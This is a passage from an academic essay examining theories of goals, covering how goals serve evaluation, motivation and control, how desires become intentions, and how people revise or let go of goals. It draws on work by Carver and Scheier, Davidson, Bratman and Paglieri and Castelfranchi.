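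Hsee and Abelson (1991), working independently, tested in *Velocity Relation* whether satisfaction depends on the rate at which an outcome changes as well as on its level. They gave people pairs of hypothetical salaries or class standings that followed different courses over time and asked which would satisfy them more. When the level was the same, people preferred a rising outcome to a steady one and a steady one to a falling one. They also preferred a fast improvement to a gradual one that ended higher. Such preferences can cost people money. For example, a salary that started at $75,000 and rose by 5 per cent a year would not overtake a steady $100,000 salary until the seventh year, by which time the steady salary would have paid almost $90,000 more.

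This is only indirect evidence for Carver and Scheier. People may like a rising salary because they expect it to be high later, in which case they care about the level after all. Also, nobody in the experiments was pursuing a goal. In 2002, Lawrence, Carver and Scheier gave people the goal of guessing which foreign words had the same meaning as an English word, then gave them made-up feedback. People's moods improved when their results seemed to be improving and worsened when their results seemed to be getting worse.

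In a 2010 experiment, which Mak also describes, Chang, Johnson and Lord varied distance and rate separately. Participants had six trials to reach a goal of correctly judging 9 out of 10 strings of letters by the rules of an artificial grammar. They received false feedback about how far they were from the goal and how fast they were approaching it. They were more satisfied when the gap was small and when progress was fast, and fast progress could partly offset the effect of a large gap. Rate therefore matters, but these results count against the claim that feeling depends on rate alone. The relative weight of distance and rate also varies. In *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, Hsee, Abelson and Peter Salovey found that rate mattered more when they framed the outcome in terms of change and when the person controlled the outcome.

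It is also unclear which rate the second loop would measure. Mak gives the example of someone aiming for 200 points who moves from 20 to 30. She has improved her score by half but closed only about 6 per cent of the gap. She could find this progress encouraging or dismal, depending on whether she compares it with her starting score or with the gap.

Frustration is difficult to explain by distance or rate. In *Escalating frustration*, a replication of a 2014 study by Yu and colleagues, participants responded to arrows on the way to a goal and were sometimes blocked before they reached it. They reported more frustration the closer they had been. Yet someone stopped near the goal is better off by distance than someone stopped far from it, and no worse off by rate, since both have halted. Expectation may be part of the explanation, because participants also found it more surprising to be stopped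 near the goal, though the original study found no such rise in surprise. But frustration also rose with effort, and surprise did not.

Two studies in *Goal Progress Velocity as a Determinant of Shortcut Behaviors* suggest that slow progress can lead employees to take shortcuts rather than work harder, because it frustrates them and makes them doubt that they will reach the goal.

Carver and Scheier's theory is most convincing for feelings that arise while someone is pursuing a goal. *Affect and the Functional Bases of Behavior* treats good and bad feelings as information about whether the agent's current behaviour is going well or badly, but a person who wants a sunny day may not be doing anything to get one. If it has rained all week, her distance from a sunny day has not changed, yet she still minds the rain. Carver and Scheier could reply that she expected the weather to have improved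 by now, but that would not explain why a widow who does not expect her husband to return still finds her life worse without him. Her evaluation depends on how far her life is from the one she wants. Carver and Scheier's second loop also needs information about that distance, because it computes how fast the distance is shrinking.

### Whether goals or values come first

The account of evaluation seems circular. It measures value by goals, so a state is good because it satisfies a goal. But Paglieri and Castelfranchi also hold that people adopt states as goals because they appraise them as good. If the woman wants company because it is good, and company is good because she wants it, the account explains neither why she wants it nor why it is good.

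They answer that the two claims apply to different goals. Evolution set her basic needs, so she did not have to find nutrition good before it became a goal. Food on the table becomes a goal because it serves that need. If it keeps doing so, it may gain what they call "evaluative autonomy", and she can begin to measure other things against it. She may come to see a well-stocked shop as good, and later the money to spend there. Each goal gets its value from an earlier one, back to the needs that evolution set.

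This removes the circle, but it does not explain why a goal keeps its value after it stops serving the need. A miser, for example, still wants money long after he has enough to eat. Castelfranchi (2022) suggests that success strengthens people's attachment to their goals and values through a kind of reward, without any reasoning on their part. That could explain the miser, but the explanation is circular again if the reward is just the satisfaction of the goal it strengthens. One way to avoid this is to compute reward from the distance to a biological set-point, such as a target blood sugar level.

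Unexpected pleasures are harder to fit into the series. On her way home, the woman passes a café where a band is playing a kind of music she has never heard, and she stands outside for ten minutes, delighted. She had not been missing this music, so the formula had no term for it. If all her goals had been satisfied, v would already have been at its maximum of zero, and the music could not have raised it. But the music did improve her evening, and the following week she goes looking for the band. Paglieri and Castelfranchi accept that a new target can emerge when something "unexpected and rewarding" interests an agent, but they do not explain which of her existing goals makes it rewarding.

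For some pleasures, there is a good candidate for the standard being met. A child who tastes her first ripe mango has never wanted a mango, but she may have an evolved standard for sweetness that nothing had engaged so strongly before. We can test this without relying on her delight alone, because if the standard serves nutrition, the mango should taste less good to her once she is full. No candidate is as clear for the music. A defender might propose a need for novelty or for closeness to other people. But if the defender chooses the need only after seeing what gave pleasure, she can explain any pleasure. Powers faced the same difficulty in identifying which perception a driver controls.

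Surprise also does not provide a standard for judging whether an outcome is good or bad. Mellers and colleagues found that surprise strengthens the emotional effect of an outcome, but their outcomes were sums of money, which the participants presumably already wanted.

In Ortony, Clore and Collins's theory, people judge events by their goals and actions by standards of conduct, but like or dislike objects according to their tastes, so not every evaluation derives from goals. On this view, the woman enjoys the music because it suits her taste, and only afterwards forms the goal of hearing the band again. People can also like something without wanting it. The 2008 answer would then explain values that grow out of needs, but not all values. Paglieri and Castelfranchi could reply that tastes are goals too, but the woman's taste would not meet their own definition of a goal, because before she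 heard the band she had no representation of its music that could have guided her towards it.

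## Motivation: giving an agent a reason to act

A woman hears an unfamiliar band outside a café and goes looking for it the following week. When she puts on her coat, she has a representation of the music she hopes to hear and an expectation that going out will lead to it. Both exist at that moment, so both can affect what she does. The music itself can't get her out of the house, because it is still an hour away and the band may not be playing at all.

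In the nineteenth century, Hermann Lotze and William James explained how the thought of a result could lead to a movement. According to their ideomotor theory, people learn to associate each movement with the effects they notice it has. The association also works in reverse, so thinking of an effect tends to activate the movement that usually produces it. *GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021) reviews experiments that support this. People start a movement sooner when its expected effect is compatible with it. For example, they press a key on the left sooner when it switches on a light on the left than when it switches on a light on the right. The light comes on only after they press the key, so it can affect how soon they press only if they anticipate it.

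But the participants had no particular reason to want a light on the left. Hommel cites a proposal by Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson that a goal-directed action requires both knowledge that the action leads to an outcome and a desire for that outcome. The key-press experiments provide evidence about the knowledge, but a theory of motivation also has to explain the desire and why it is sometimes strong enough to make someone act.

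### Drive and incentive

In 1918 the American psychologist Robert Woodworth borrowed the word "drive" from mechanics, where it means the energy that makes a machine go. Clark Hull's 1943 theory tied drives to bodily deficits, such as a lack of food or water. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Motivation*, describes how hunger sets off behaviour that corrects the deficit, such as finding and eating food.

The psychologist Gordon Bower gives the example of a person who is too hot. Heat-sensitive cells in her hypothalamus detect the heat, her capillaries widen, and she begins to sweat. She also feels an urge to take off some clothes or stand in the shade. On a pure drive theory, the heat pushes her to do these things even if she doesn't imagine how pleasant the shade will be.

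A drive that comes only from a deficit, such as hunger, can't explain why equally hungry animals work harder for some rewards than for others. In 1942 Leo Crespi trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, and they ran faster for larger amounts. When he cut some rats' reward from 256 pellets to 16, they soon ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16. The cut had not made them less hungry, so the most likely explanation is that they had come to expect less or were reacting to the disappointment.

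Psychologists call the pull of an expected outcome its incentive. Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, in *Motivation*, note that Hull and his colleague Kenneth Spence captured the desirability of an outcome in two components, need and incentive. The two men combined them differently. Let H be the strength of a habit, D the drive and K the incentive. If we leave out some further terms, the tendency to act, E, is:

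Hull: E = H × D × K

Spence: E = H × (D + K)

Suppose a man has just finished a large dinner, so that D is 0, and a waiter brings out a cheesecake for which K is 5. Let H be 1. Hull's formula gives 0, so the man should leave the cake alone however good it looks. Spence's formula gives 5, which is closer to how people behave. Yet adding D to a fixed K is not quite right either, because the deficit changes how attractive the outcome is. The same cake would have tempted him more before dinner.

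In these terms, what Paglieri and Castelfranchi call an "anticipatory drive" is an incentive. A drive in Hull's sense requires no representation of a future state, so it can move an animal without a goal. The woman in the cold room might get up because the cold makes her restless, or because she is thinking of her friend's warm kitchen. An observer could find out which by telling her that her friend's heating has also failed. That would greatly weaken the second motive but not the first, because she would be just as cold as before.

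### Expectancy and value

An attractive outcome may still be a poor reason to act if the action is unlikely to bring it about. Expectancy-value theories therefore multiply the two:

motivation = expectancy × value

Suppose the woman could visit either of two people. An evening with her oldest friend has a value of 10, but he usually works late, so the probability of finding him at home is only 0.2. An evening with her neighbour has a value of 4, and the probability of finding the neighbour at home is 0.9.

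| | Value | Expectancy | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest friend | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Neighbour | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

She is more strongly motivated to visit her neighbour, although she would enjoy the evening with her friend more. She would be more motivated to visit her friend only if the probability of finding him at home rose above 0.36. If she rings him first and learns that he is at home, her motivation to visit him rises from 2 to 10, even though she likes him no more than before.

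The values can come from the evaluation formula, in which a friend's company raised the evening's score from −13 to −3, a gain of 10. Motivation requires a second number, which comes from her beliefs about her own actions.

"Expectancy" has to mean the difference that acting would make, and not just how likely the outcome is. A sunny day may have a value of 10 and a probability of 0.7, but nothing the woman does will change the weather. If p₁ is the probability of the outcome when she acts and p₀ its probability when she doesn't, a better rule is:

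motivation = (p₁ − p₀) × value

For the sunny day this gives (0.7 − 0.7) × 10, which is zero. She can want something very much, and confidently expect it, without having any motivation to act. (The table assumes that neither person would call on her if she stayed at home.)

Acting also has downsides. If walking through the cold to her neighbour's house counts as a loss of 4, the balance is −0.4 and she stays in. This is one reason people can find an evening bad and do nothing about it.

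For some goals, value depends on expectancy. In his 1957 theory of achievement, John Atkinson assumed that success is worth more the harder it is to get, and set the value of succeeding at a task to 1 − p, where p is the probability of success. Expectancy times value is then p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for both an easy task with p = 0.9 and a hard one with p = 0.1, but 0.25 when p = 0.5. Someone who cares about achievement should therefore prefer tasks of medium difficulty. A hungry person looking for food has no such preference, because food that is easy to find is just as filling.

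Even a correct rule for choosing a goal would not determine how hard a person tries. Jack Brehm and Elizabeth Self argued that effort depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the importance of the outcome. A very thirsty man does not turn on a tap with more force than a slightly thirsty one, but he would keep trying for longer if the tap were stiff.

Choosing which number to enter as a person's value is also hard. Bargh and colleagues describe David McClelland's work on two ways of measuring which kinds of incentive attract people, such as achievement, power or intimacy: a questionnaire and the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures. McClelland found that the stories predicted what people did spontaneously, while the questionnaires predicted what they decided to do after careful thought. So the woman might have one value for company that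 predicts whether she wanders over to her neighbour's house and another that predicts whether she joins a club.

These measurements matter because a theory of motivation can easily become true by definition. Mele (1996), in *Motivation and Intention*, defends a thesis that links what people intentionally do at a given time to what they are most strongly motivated to do then. Such a link explains nothing if the only evidence that the woman was most strongly motivated to visit her neighbour is that she did so. With separate estimates of value and expectancy, a psychologist could predict the visit and might be wrong.

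### Causes and reasons

Paglieri and Castelfranchi say that goals are "anticipatory drives" and also provide "teleological reasons". Some philosophers would object to combining the two. A loud bang can cause someone to jump without giving her a reason to jump, and someone with an excellent reason to visit the dentist may never go. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) accepted that there are mental causes but held that "a motive is not a cause at all".

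In his reply, *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson held that a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The woman wants company and believes that walking to her friend's house will get her some. Suppose she also needs milk, and there is a shop on the way. She now has two reasons to take the walk, but she may be going only for the company and would have left the milk until tomorrow. Both reasons justify the walk equally well, so something else must make one of them the reason *why* she goes. Davidson's answer is that her wish for company, not her need for milk, causes her to go.

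Davidson's account has a considerable advantage over the rival view that her reason is whatever she would sincerely give if asked. The rival view works in simple cases, but people can be wrong about themselves. She may be embarrassed at being lonely, and so sincerely say that she went out for milk. Davidson's account explains what she is mistaken about.

Davidson did not show that a reason is *nothing but* a cause. In a later essay, he imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man he is holding on a rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused his hand to loosen, but he did not let go for that reason. Davidson concluded that the desire and belief must cause the action in the right way, and despaired of spelling out what that way is.

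The control function may supply part of the answer. If the climber had meant to drop the man and the rope had caught on his glove, he would have shaken it free, whereas in Davidson's case he would have been glad that it caught. Harry Frankfurt argued similarly in 1978 that what matters is whether the person guides a movement while it is happening, not what set it off. If that is right, an anticipated result counts as the reason for an action only when it also serves as the action's target. This is still difficult to apply to actions that are over too quickly to correct.

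Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) separates two senses of "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is a psychological state that explains why someone acted. If the woman's friend has moved away without telling her, she has no normative reason to go to his old house. She still has a motivating reason, since she wants to see him and believes he is there.

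Smith argued that every motivating reason includes a desire, based on the different directions of fit of beliefs and desires. If a thermometer and a thermostat dial both show 21 degrees in a room that is at 16, we should correct the thermometer, but the heater should warm the room to match the dial. Similarly, a person tends to give up a belief when she perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to persist when the world doesn't match it and disposes her to change the world. Smith argued that having a motivating reason partly consists in having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, which is a desire.

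The comparison with the dial also shows a limit of the argument. The target-state of any control system has this direction of fit, so direction of fit distinguishes a goal from a prediction but not motivation from control. The thermostat lacks the other part of Smith's account, a belief that doing one thing would bring about another. It switches on the heater without representing what the heater will do. The woman can consider going to her friend's house before she moves, and decide against it because of what she thinks would happen.

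Reasons can also lie in the past. Anscombe calls motive a wider notion than intention, and gratitude shows why. A man who brings soup to a neighbour because she once nursed him through an illness aims to give her supper. But to explain why he cooks for her and not for the equally hungry man next door, we have to mention what she did for him, which the phrase "teleological reasons" leaves out.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi could adopt Davidson's view, on which the same state both causes the woman to walk and makes sense of her walking. They would then need only one motivation function, which "drive" and "reason" would both describe. But this works only for agents that represent what their actions would achieve, so it does not cover every mechanism that corrects a bodily deficit.

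### Schroeder's three faces of desire

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) also divides its subject into three, but in a different way. People who desire something are usually motivated to get it, tend to feel pleasure when they get it, and find it rewarding. Most philosophers had treated motivation as the essential part of desire, but Schroeder argues that reward is.

By "reward" he means a kind of learning, not a pleasant feeling or a prize. When the woman finds the band again, a signal in her brain strengthens whatever tendencies led her to it, such as turning left at the café. On his theory, to desire something for its own sake is to have a brain in which representations of it tend to trigger that signal. Motivation and pleasure are normal effects of desire, but a person could lose either and still desire things.

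Motivation in Schroeder's sense matches the motivation function fairly well, since both concern how a desired state leads to action. Pleasure corresponds only partly to the evaluation function. Schroeder takes pleasure to represent a change in how well a person's desires are being satisfied, compared with what she expected, while the evaluation function also covers situations that have not changed, such as that of the widow who no longer expects her husband to return.

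Schroeder's three faces of desire do not include control. He discusses how desires influence movement, but does not treat the correction of errors as a separate aspect of desire. The 2008 list, meanwhile, does not include reward. The closest counterpart in Castelfranchi's work is the reinforcement that strengthens a habit, which he distinguishes from the goals an agent represents. Castelfranchi can therefore describe, without mentioning a goal, the process that Schroeder places at the centre of desire.

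Castelfranchi and Schroeder would also disagree about the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that Galen Strawson described in *Mental Reality* (1994). They are rooted to the ground and care deeply about the weather, but have no disposition to act. Castelfranchi's definition requires that a goal could eventually steer behaviour, so the Weather Watchers have no goals. Schroeder can say that they have desires, if good weather produces the right kind of learning in them. His theory therefore deals more easily than Castelfranchi's with a wish for sunshine, but less easily with a man who fills in his tax return only because he must. The completed form is a goal in Castelfranchi's sense, and the man checks every line against it, but he does not desire it for its own sake.

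### Whether motives explain behaviour

All of these accounts assume that a person's desire for a result helps explain why she acted. Psychologists have also proposed much more general motives, including the need to belong, the desire for status and the need for competence. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, argue that these are black boxes. Monkeys will work on puzzles, and people will study a subject for years, without any obvious reward. Attributing both to a need for competence does not explain what the need is or how it produces the behaviour.

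Murayama and Jach worry that explaining behaviour by a need for competence seems complete, so researchers stop looking for the mechanism. They compare it to saying that a smaller person inside someone generates the motivation, which leaves the smaller person's behaviour unexplained. They do not think such explanations are circular, because a need for competence also predicts behaviour that nobody has observed yet.

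They sketch a mechanism for curiosity as an alternative. A learner notices a gap in her knowledge, estimates how rewarding the missing information would be, and looks for it if the estimate is high enough. Finding it feels good, so she values similar information more in future. What she has learned also makes her aware of further gaps. A system that worked this way would keep exploring as if it had a need for competence, although nothing in it represents that need.

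Sheldon and Ryan (2025), in *Beyond reductionism*, reply that the model only works if a person already has the motive it is supposed to replace. Someone with no wish to know more would not notice a gap in her knowledge, or would not care about it. They think such computations explain how people carry out their motives, but not why they act. A student who decides to become a researcher may organize years of daily behaviour around that goal. Sheldon and Ryan also cite evidence that students become more engaged and perform better when teachers learn to support their autonomy.

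In their *Response to the critiques (and encouragements) on our critique of motivation constructs* (2025), Murayama and Jach deny that they want to replace motives with computations, and admit that some of their sentences were misleading. They agree that general motives are useful for prediction, but accept a comparison of these motives with the equator, which helps navigators but has no effect on ships. An experiment can establish that training for teachers works. Establishing that the training works *by* satisfying a need for autonomy is much harder, because researchers have not defined that need precisely enough to separate it from everything else the training changes.

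They extend the criticism to expectancy-value theories. Saying that people pursue what they value and expect to get describes what a mind does, but not how it does it. They compare this to multiplication. One system might work out 7 × 8 by adding 7 eight times, and another by splitting the problem into easier products. Both give 56, but the first should take longer as the multiplier grows, so an experimenter could tell them apart by timing them. Similarly, the rule that gave 2 for one friend and 3.6 for the other does not explain how the woman arrived at a value of 10, or whether she multiplied at all.

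This seems right, but it is a reason to add a mechanism to the rule, not to give up the rule. The curiosity model also leaves things unexplained. Schuetze and Rutten, in another commentary, point out that a reward for knowledge is as much a black box as a need for competence, and Murayama and Jach concede that any such model has to assume something that starts behaviour. The philosopher David Spurrett adds that Murayama and Jach neglect competition between tendencies to act, in both their diagnosis and their proposed remedy. A person cannot stand and lie down at the same time, so a theory of motivation has to explain how one tendency prevails over the others. The expectancy-value rule at least addresses that problem.

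The dispute weakens the case for general needs more than the claim that goals motivate action. In Murayama and Jach's own model, the learner acts because she anticipates getting information, but she need not anticipate becoming competent. If she reads about volcanoes every night because each answer is satisfying, her growing expertise is a by-product, as protein is for someone who eats because he is hungry. If she reads to qualify as a geologist, competence is one of her goals. A psychologist who attributes a need for competence to her in both cases misses this difference.

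### How much of the distinction comes from cybernetics

Of the two texts that Paglieri and Castelfranchi credited, the 1943 essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow contains only the control function. It has no measure of how good or bad a situation is, so a torpedo that misses a ship has an error but is not badly off. The essay does discuss anticipation, as when a cat runs to where a mouse is heading, but the cat's prediction helps it catch the mouse and does not explain why it wants one.

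Bloom quotes the problem that Miller, Galanter and Pribram set themselves in their 1960 book, which was to describe "how actions are controlled by an organism's internal representation of its universe". This is still control, but it now relies on a representation inside the agent, and the test-operate-test-exit unit is their account of how that control works. They call the representation the Image, and include a person's values in it as well as her factual knowledge. Her values therefore do not depend on which plan she is carrying out, and she could use them to judge a situation that she is doing nothing about. This covers most of the evaluation function, although they do not describe it as a use of goals.

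Their treatment of motivation is further from the 2008 version. They divide a motive into a value, which belongs to the Image, and an intention, which belongs to the plan. They define an intention as the unfinished part of a plan that someone has begun to carry out. A carpenter who has struck a nail twice intends the remaining blows, but what she hopes to gain by them is not part of the intention.

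Miller and colleagues also deny that a plan needs a special force to set it going. They argue that people carry out plans because they are alive, and that a living person is always carrying out some plan. The question is then which plan, and values help to answer it. This is a good reply to Guthrie's complaint about the rat buried in thought, since on their view the rat was never motionless. Their view also allows an anticipated result to decide between two plans, as it does in the expectancy-value rule. But they do not identify this as a separate function of goals, or discuss whether such a result is a cause or a reason.

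Cybernetics is therefore a sound precedent for the control function of goals, a partial one for evaluation and a weak one for motivation. Neither text presents the three as different uses of the same goal. Hommel credits the 1960 book with helping to bring goals back into psychology after behaviourists had ridiculed them for decades, which may be why later writers cite it so generously. Incentive theory and the philosophy of action are closer precedents for the idea that an anticipated result gives an agent a reason to act.

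## How goals are adopted, pursued and dropped

The expectancy-value rule can help the woman choose between visiting her oldest friend and visiting her neighbour, but it doesn't explain why she thought of those two visits or what has to happen between preferring one and setting out. In 2007, Paglieri and Castelfranchi published a model of how a desire becomes an intention, meaning a goal the agent has chosen to pursue, together with an action she has chosen as the means.

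Paglieri and Castelfranchi base their model on the assumption that a thinking agent can't activate, prefer, plan for or pursue a goal without beliefs that support it, though these beliefs may be implicit. They sort the beliefs into classes and assign each class to one of four stages.

| Stage | Beliefs that move the goal on | Beliefs that stop it | Status of a goal that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
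| Activation | Triggering, conditional | None | Active |
| Evaluation | None needed | That it is satisfied, self-realising or impossible | Pursuable |
| Deliberation | Value, urgency | Cost, incompatibility | Chosen |
| Checking | Means-end | Incompetence, lack of conditions | Executive |

They named the control, evaluation and motivation functions the following year but did not match them to the stages. Most of the matches are clear from an example in which the woman's goal is to spend the evening with her friend.

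### From a passing thought to a bus journey

A triggering belief activates a goal by association. The woman notices that it is Thursday, the evening she used to spend with her friend, and she wants to see him. A conditional belief activates a goal that applies only under a certain condition. She may have a standing goal of visiting her friends when they are ill, which has no effect on her until she hears that he has flu. In both cases, motivation begins when she anticipates a result that could move her to act. The evaluation function may also contribute, if she finds her evening bad and thinks of a visit as a remedy, but she can think of him on a Thursday without finding anything wrong with her evening.

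In this model, the next stage, "evaluation", rules out goals that there is no point in pursuing. The name is misleading, because the stage does not measure how good or bad a situation is. The woman goes no further if she believes that her friend is already in her kitchen, that he is certain to come over anyway, or that he has emigrated to Australia. Acting makes no difference in any of these cases. In the rule (p₁ − p₀) × value, both probabilities are 1 if he is there or sure to come, and both are 0 if he is in Australia. The stage therefore tests the expectancy half of motivation and ignores value. It also uses a comparison from control, since she can't tell whether a goal is satisfied without comparing it with the present state. A goal that fails this test can still serve the evaluation function.

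She doesn't need to believe that the evening with him is possible, as long as she doesn't believe that it is impossible. *Argumentation-based intention formation process* (Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and colleagues, 2019) keeps this asymmetry in a formal version of the model, using a rescue robot as an example. A goal passes the evaluation stage unless the robot has a good argument against it, whereas the other three stages require an argument in its favour. If the robot can carry only 80 kilograms and an injured man weighs 90, it has a good argument against the goal of taking him to hospital and can't pursue it.

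The filter is only as reliable as the beliefs it uses, and goals can influence those beliefs. *The role of goals in belief selection* (2009) argues that when an agent has no more reason to hold one belief than another, its desires may determine which it adopts. If her friend's light is on but his car has gone, the woman's hope that he is at home may lead her to conclude that he is.

At the deliberation stage, she weighs the evening with her friend against her other pursuable goals. She may decide against it because a taxi would cost too much, or because it is incompatible with something else she wants. She can't spend the same evening both in company and alone. A visit and a film don't exclude each other, but she has only one free evening. Visiting her friend and visiting her neighbour may be two means to the same end, so that either makes the other unnecessary.

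Preference beliefs settle such conflicts. A value belief concerns how much a goal matters to her at present, and an urgency belief concerns when it will become impossible. She may care slightly more about the film and still visit her friend, because he leaves tomorrow for six months and the film runs until Sunday. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues use a simpler rule. Their robot has 85 units of energy. Taking a casualty to hospital would use 65, and answering a call for help elsewhere would use 30, so it can't do both. It takes the casualty to hospital because that goal has an importance of 0.9, against 0.7 for answering the call. Under the same rule, she would choose the film over visiting her friend, unless the importance ratings already allowed for urgency.

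Deliberation depends heavily on the evaluation function, because the woman has to judge each possible evening by what she cares about. It also involves motivation, because she chooses an evening for what she expects it to be like.

She then has to check she can act. She will stop if she believes she couldn't find the house (an incompetence belief) or that the buses have finished for the night (a lack-of-conditions belief). She also needs a means-end belief, such as that the number 12 bus will get her there. Once she sets out, the control function keeps her on the right route. If nobody answers the door, she may revise a belief and conclude that he is out, or find a fault in her plan, such as having pressed the wrong bell.

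A person can choose a goal long before acting on it. Castelfranchi gives the example of someone who decides in February to spend Easter in Capri. He calls this an intention "in agenda". The person is doing nothing about Capri yet, but the decision already limits what else she can plan for Easter.

### An intention as a compound

Paglieri and Castelfranchi define an intention by its parts:

intention that p = chosen goal p + chosen goal of doing A + belief that A is a means to p

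Here p is the evening with her friend and A is the bus journey to his house. For her to act on the intention now, the goal of doing A must also have passed the checking stage. She may be vague about A at first, intending to see him before he leaves and working out how later. But she can't intend p without intending to do *something* about it. They compare this with the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's remark that "it shall be the case that p" roughly means "I shall do what is necessary to make it the case that p". Similarly, Castelfranchi thinks that a man who says he intends John to go to Naples can only mean that he intends to bring this about.

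*Intentions in the Light of Goals* (Castelfranchi, 2014) points out that an intention can fail in two ways because it has two parts, an action and the goal it serves. For example, a woman might intend to take the bus to a friend's house to see him. If she twists her ankle on the way to the bus stop, she fails to carry out the action. If she reaches the house and he is out, she has carried out the action but not achieved the goal. She could also achieve the goal without the action, by meeting him in the street.

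The philosopher Michael Bratman took a different view in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he called intentions "distinctive states of mind, on a par with beliefs and desires". He thought they were distinct from desires because an intention controls what someone does, whereas a desire can only influence it. The woman can want to see her friend on Saturday and also want to spend that day in Paris. Once she intends to see him, she treats the question as settled, works out how to get there, and rules out Paris. She doesn't reopen the question whenever something else appeals to her. Bratman thought that people need intentions because they have little time to deliberate and must coordinate with each other and with their own future actions. Computer scientists adopted his view in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model of artificial agents, in which all three states are basic.

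Paglieri and Castelfranchi describe Bratman's intentions as atoms and their own as molecules built from goals and beliefs. They agree with him that intentions exist and matter, but argue that breaking them down explains how an intention comes about and what it shares with a desire. It also allows for intentions that never began as desires, as when the woman visits her friend only because she promised. They claim that their theory still accounts for everything Bratman wanted to explain, including why people resist changing their intentions.

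That last claim is doubtful. On their definition, a goal that conflicts with others is chosen only while the agent prefers none of the others to it. Suppose the woman decides at six o'clock to visit her friend, and at seven she sees a poster for a concert that appeals to her slightly more. The visit is then no longer a chosen goal, so by the definition she no longer intends to go. Bratman would expect her to stick to her plan unless she had a good reason to reconsider it.

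Paglieri and Castelfranchi listed this persistence among the problems they still had to solve. Castelfranchi later wrote that choosing a goal commits the agent to it and gives it priority over new competitors. This account fits the concert case, but it assumes, as part of choosing, much of what led Bratman to treat intentions as basic. The molecular theory explains where intentions come from better than why they last. It would explain their persistence better if it could derive the commitment from something simpler, such as the woman's belief that changing her plans would be a nuisance.

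### How a goal ends

One visit permanently satisfies the woman's goal of saying goodbye to her friend before he leaves, but an evening with him satisfies her wish for company only until she feels lonely again. Castelfranchi (1996), in *Reasons*, attributes changes in goals to the agent's internal cycles as well as to changes in the world. Hunger is one such cycle. The goal of eating is inactive between meals, but we would not say that the person has given it up.

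An agent may also come to believe that a goal is impossible. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (Shapiro and Brewka, 2007) proposes a theory in which the agent then drops the goal, but may readopt it on discovering that the belief was mistaken. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues instead return the goal to the active state, so the agent still has it but does not pursue it. Their treatment is closer to how people behave when a goal matters to them. A woman who hears that snow has closed the roads still wants to see her friend, so she listens for news of the roads.

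When a better goal displaces an existing one, the robot moves the old goal from chosen back to pursuable and releases any resources reserved for it. Similarly, the woman who prefers the concert sets the visit aside but can choose it again if the concert is cancelled. The robot cancels a goal when the reason for it no longer holds, as the woman might if she had planned to visit only because her friend had flu and then heard that he was well. The robot also cancels goals that have stayed at one stage for too long, because a chosen goal that it never acts on could keep resources reserved indefinitely.

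People often adjust a goal instead of dropping it. Theobald (2025), in *How much do people revise their goals*, reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. A runner who aims to finish in 50 minutes and takes 58 might aim for 55 next time. The gap between goal and performance had a correlation of .51 with the size of the revision, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. People's confidence in their own ability, which resembles the model's beliefs about competence, explained much of this link. Lowering a target reduces the gap, as running faster does. But raising a target after success creates a new gap, so people can't simply be trying to keep the gap small.

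### Letting go of a goal

Suppose a man trains as a concert pianist until he injures his hand at 25, and then becomes an accountant. At 45, he no longer practises, and the thought of a concert career doesn't motivate him to do anything. Yet when he hears a pianist his age on the radio, he compares his life with the one he had wanted and finds it worse. He still evaluates his life by a goal he has stopped pursuing.

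If he would go back to the piano if a surgeon could repair his hand, he still has the goal in Castelfranchi's sense, because it could still guide his behaviour. But he might turn down the operation because he is content with his present life, and still regret what he lost at 25. He would then no longer have the goal but would still judge his past by the standard it gave him, and the definition of a goal no longer covers that standard.

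A Scientific American article about the psychologist Carsten Wrosch distinguished letting go of goals from taking up new ones. According to Wrosch, letting go means withdrawing both commitment and effort. The pianist has withdrawn his effort, but his regret suggests that he may still be partly committed. Wrosch says that letting go prevents repeated failures and leads to less stress, depression and intrusive thoughts.

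Researchers usually measure this ability with a questionnaire that asks people how easily they reduce their effort and commitment when they have to give up an important goal, and how readily they find other goals to pursue. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 31 samples, Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath found that the ability to let go correlated only .08 with quality of life, compared with .19 for the ability to take up new goals. Letting go was more closely related to fewer problems such as depression (−.12) than to positive signs such as life satisfaction (.02).

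These effects are small, but the pattern makes sense if letting go lowers the weight of an unmet goal. In the evaluation formula, a lower weight reduces a loss without adding pleasure. The correlations could also arise because people who are less depressed find it easier to let go.

*A Meta-Analytic Review and Conceptual Model of Goal Adjustment*, a much larger synthesis by Riddell, combined 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies of what leads people to adjust their goals and how they fare afterwards. It separates people's general flexibility from how they adjust a particular goal. The distinction matters because even if flexible people are slightly happier on average, the pianist wouldn't necessarily be happier if he stopped caring about music.

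The psychologist Lucas Keller told Scientific American that people who habitually make if-then plans sometimes have more trouble giving up a goal, but that once they do, they are better at finding and pursuing new ones. Bratman's theory may explain the trouble, since it holds that plans are useful partly because people don't readily reconsider them.

### The order of the stages and the role of emotion

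Paglieri and Castelfranchi raised several doubts about their own model, including whether its stages are in the right order. People sometimes plan before they deliberate. The woman may not realise that visiting her friend conflicts with seeing the film until she works out that the bus takes an hour each way. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues met the same difficulty. Their robot has to look for plans during deliberation, because it can't detect a conflict over energy without knowing how much each plan would use. At the checking stage, it only has to establish whether circumstances allow the plan.

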